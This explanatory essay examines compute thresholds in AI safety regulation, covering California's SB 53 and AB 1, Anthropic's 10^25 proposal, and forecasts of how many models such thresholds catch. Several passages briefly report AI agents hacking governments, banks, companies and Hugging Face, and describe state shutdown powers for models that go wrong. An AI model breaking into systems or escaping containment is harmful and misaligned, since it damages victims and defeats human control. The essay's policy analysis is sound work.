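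An executive order is faster to make and to undo. President Biden's 2023 order set a temporary threshold of 10^26 operations and required the Commerce Secretary to define a replacement and update it regularly. President Trump revoked the order less than 15 months after Biden signed it. In January 2025 the Commerce Department included a 10^26 threshold in the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export controls, and about four months later it announced that it would withdraw the whole framework.

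AI companies can change their own capability thresholds faster than any government can. In August 2026, OpenAI decided its framework was too narrow, and it needed nobody's permission to revise it. A company can loosen a threshold just as quickly. The pretraining-loss limits that Pachocki proposed would have a similar weakness because, as Kaplan describes them, each laboratory would adopt them individually.

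### California's yearly review

California's legislators considered letting officials change the threshold. *SB 1047*, a 2024 bill that was vetoed, would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year, starting by January 2027. An early version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general change the definition of a large developer, according to an analysis by the California Assembly.

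SB 53 as enacted gives no official the power to move a threshold. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the Department of Technology reviews the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" each year and recommends changes, which only the legislature can make. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in its register of agency reports, lists the first report as due on 1 January 2027.

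The department must consider the thresholds in federal law and international standards. If a federal law or regulation defines these terms, the department must follow that definition as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow. It must also consider the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies. Under the other criteria, developers should be able to work out whether the law covers them as early as possible, preferably before training. The test should also be simple, and outsiders should be able to check the result.

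Compute meets the practical criteria better than capability does, because nobody can test a model before it exists. Compute does less well on whether outsiders can check it, as the overestimates of Anthropic's compute totals show.

The definition of a frontier model is supposed to cover models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which is a standard of how advanced a model is rather than how dangerous it is. This standard would have supported raising the threshold while leading models were using more compute every year, but it supports lowering the threshold if most frontier models now take fewer than 10^26 operations. It gives the department little reason to recommend covering older types of model that are still dangerous. In SB 53's findings, the California Legislature accepted that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic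 risks, and left that problem to future legislation.

The evidence is also changing faster than the review can collect it. The California Department of Technology accepted public input only until the start of June 2026. Anthropic's proposal for a lower threshold and its disclosure about its 2026 models both came later, so commenters could not address them. The department can still consider both because it must assess recent developments.

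### The recommendations of November 2026

A California review separate from the Department of Technology's yearly report moved much faster. In September 2026 Newsom ordered a group of experts to recommend updates to the state's AI safety laws. Johnson (2026) reports in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* that the order followed cyberattacks by AI agents on governments, banks and private companies. The state published the recommendations, which came from the Government Operations Agency, on 18 November.

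The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes a framework in which the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more incidents and prepare ways to shut down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and could cap the use of AI to design its successors.

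Baseline standards for every company would make the compute threshold less important, because companies with models below it would still have some duties. The shutdown power resembles the FAA's power to ground an aircraft. Johnson says it would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. An official could use it on a dangerous model without first changing the definition of a frontier model.

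Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 had already failed to cover at least one serious incident, a hack involving OpenAI. Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, calls this a mistake.

An attack like the one by AI agents on Hugging Face could fall outside SB 53 for two reasons. The model may have been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, or the attack may not have caused death or bodily injury, which the law requires for a loss of control to count as a critical safety incident. Lowering the compute threshold would solve only the first problem. A model trained with 10^27 operations could break into another company's computers without meeting the loss-of-control part of the definition.

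Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The first bills arrived on 7 December. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that one of them, AB 1, would lower SB 53's threshold to 10^25, place evaluators inside companies and treat self-improving AI as a catastrophic risk. Another, SB 27, could limit how fast companies' models gain capabilities and would let the government change those limits over time.

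AB 1 came less than three months after Newsom's order, but the bill would take effect in January 2028 at the earliest unless legislators passed it as an urgent measure by a two-thirds vote. California laws normally take effect the January after they pass. At the sixfold rate, a model that takes 7 × 10^25 operations now would take 10^25 by then. AB 1 would tighten the threshold tenfold, but better algorithms would have cancelled most of that tightening before the law took effect.

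### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic had called for the lower threshold on 10 June and had also asked Congress not to override state laws without passing a rigorous federal law (Reuters, *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*, 2026).

Anthropic (2026) proposes that a government agency review the criteria for coverage at least once a year. The rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The company bases this scope on its current understanding of how much training a potentially dangerous model requires. It expects that amount may fall, in which case it says a capability threshold may make more sense.

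In October David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, attacked a bill circulating in Congress that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his objection that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He thought some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies.

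Sacks is right that 10^25 operations is no longer a large amount. At $2 per chip-hour, a training run of that size costs about $14 million, which many startups can raise. A law that relied on this threshold alone would cover companies with a few dozen employees.

Under Anthropic's June proposal, though, such a startup would be exempt until it passed one of the financial thresholds. If the bill keeps those conditions, most of the objection fails for now. The word "eventually" is still partly justified. Anthropic would adjust the $500 million figure for inflation but not for the industry's growth, so more companies would pass it each year. But a company with that much AI revenue can afford an outside evaluator and is hard to call a small startup.

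A better objection to the 10^25 threshold is that it would cover many harmless models from large companies. Anthropic would require regular independent evaluations and a risk report every six months, so a company might have to examine models that nobody considers dangerous. How much this matters depends on whether evaluators could assess ordinary models quickly and spend most of their time on the strongest ones.

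The lower figure would also match the EU's. Companies that sell in Europe already have to know whether their models exceed 10^25, so they would have little extra to calculate if the United States used the same number.

Another common complaint about safety rules is that large laboratories support them to keep out competitors. Mowshowitz expects this charge against the California bills and replies that their meaningful restrictions apply only to frontier laboratories, which would be at a disadvantage. This is a good reply, but it would weaken if the exemption for small developers shrank.

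### How many models a fixed threshold catches

A regulator also has to know how many models it will need to supervise. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast this number in April 2025. It started from the world's total AI compute, which it assumed would grow by about 4.1 times a year. That rate is a weighted average of a detailed forecast of 3.4 and a historical rate of 6.3, with the forecast given three times the weight. The paper then assumed that 40 per cent of the total would go to training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028.

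Kumar and Manning then divided the training compute among models of different sizes. From 2017 to 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90 per cent of it, and models in the next size range down used about 9 per cent. They assumed that this pattern would continue, with the year's largest model using between 5 and 50 per cent of the total. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values. The table gives the median results, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

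| Year | All models above 10^25 by year's end | All models above 10^26 by year's end | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

When Kumar and Manning wrote, there were about 30 public models above 10^25 and two above 10^26. In the median forecast, the number above 10^25 grows more than fivefold by the end of 2028, with more models added each year than the year before. The actual counts from 2020 to 2023 fell within the method's 90 per cent intervals, but the researchers had fitted the method to data from those years.

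The forecast for the end of 2026 is almost due, but it is hard to check because any count depends heavily on outside estimates of training compute. If these are generally too high, as Anthropic says they have been for its own models, the count will include too many models. Anthropic's disclosure also makes the upper end of the 10^26 forecast, 38 models, look less likely. Kumar and Manning extrapolated from years in which developers improved their models largely by using more compute, and at least one leading company has since relied more on better algorithms.

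The forecast doesn't directly measure the future workload of the EU's AI Office either. It includes models that their developers never offer in Europe, and some image and video generators that may not count as general-purpose. It leaves out modified versions of existing models, which can bring new companies under the rules. Kumar and Manning suggest that governments prepare for growth by hiring more staff and reducing the duties for less risky models, or by excluding some models altogether.

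### A threshold that follows the largest model

Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that depends on the largest training run so far. Every three months, for example, a regulator could record the compute used to train the largest model. Any model trained in the next three months with at least a tenth of that amount would be in the stricter tier. If the largest model had taken 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. If somebody then trained a model with 2 × 10^27 operations, the threshold would rise to 2 × 10^26 at the next update.

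The number of new models in this tier stays at about 15 a year, so the regulator could plan its staffing. The table overstates the contrast with a fixed threshold, because its columns for 10^25 and 10^26 are cumulative. The median forecast for new models above 10^25 rises from 22 in 2025 to 48 in 2028. A threshold at a third of the largest run would catch about seven new models a year, and one at a thirtieth would catch just over 20.

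A relative threshold would adjust without a vote or a rule-making, but the regulator would have to know the size of the largest run, which companies keep secret. A developer planning a long project could not be sure which tier its model would fall into, contrary to California's aim of telling developers early. One company could also move its competitors into the lighter tier by training an enormous model. In the example, a model trained with 10^26 operations would be in the strict tier one quarter, and an identical model would fall into the lighter tier the next quarter.

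Kumar and Manning say the choice between an absolute and a relative threshold depends partly on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from being close to the frontier. A relative threshold, like the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities, is better for finding unfamiliar dangers than for controlling known ones.

For a known danger, a relative threshold would move in the wrong direction. Kumar and Manning cite growth of four to five times a year in the compute used for frontier models, so the threshold would rise at about that rate. Meanwhile, better algorithms would cut the compute needed for the dangerous ability to a sixth each year. The ratio of the threshold to the compute needed would grow about 27-fold a year, compared with sixfold for a fixed threshold.
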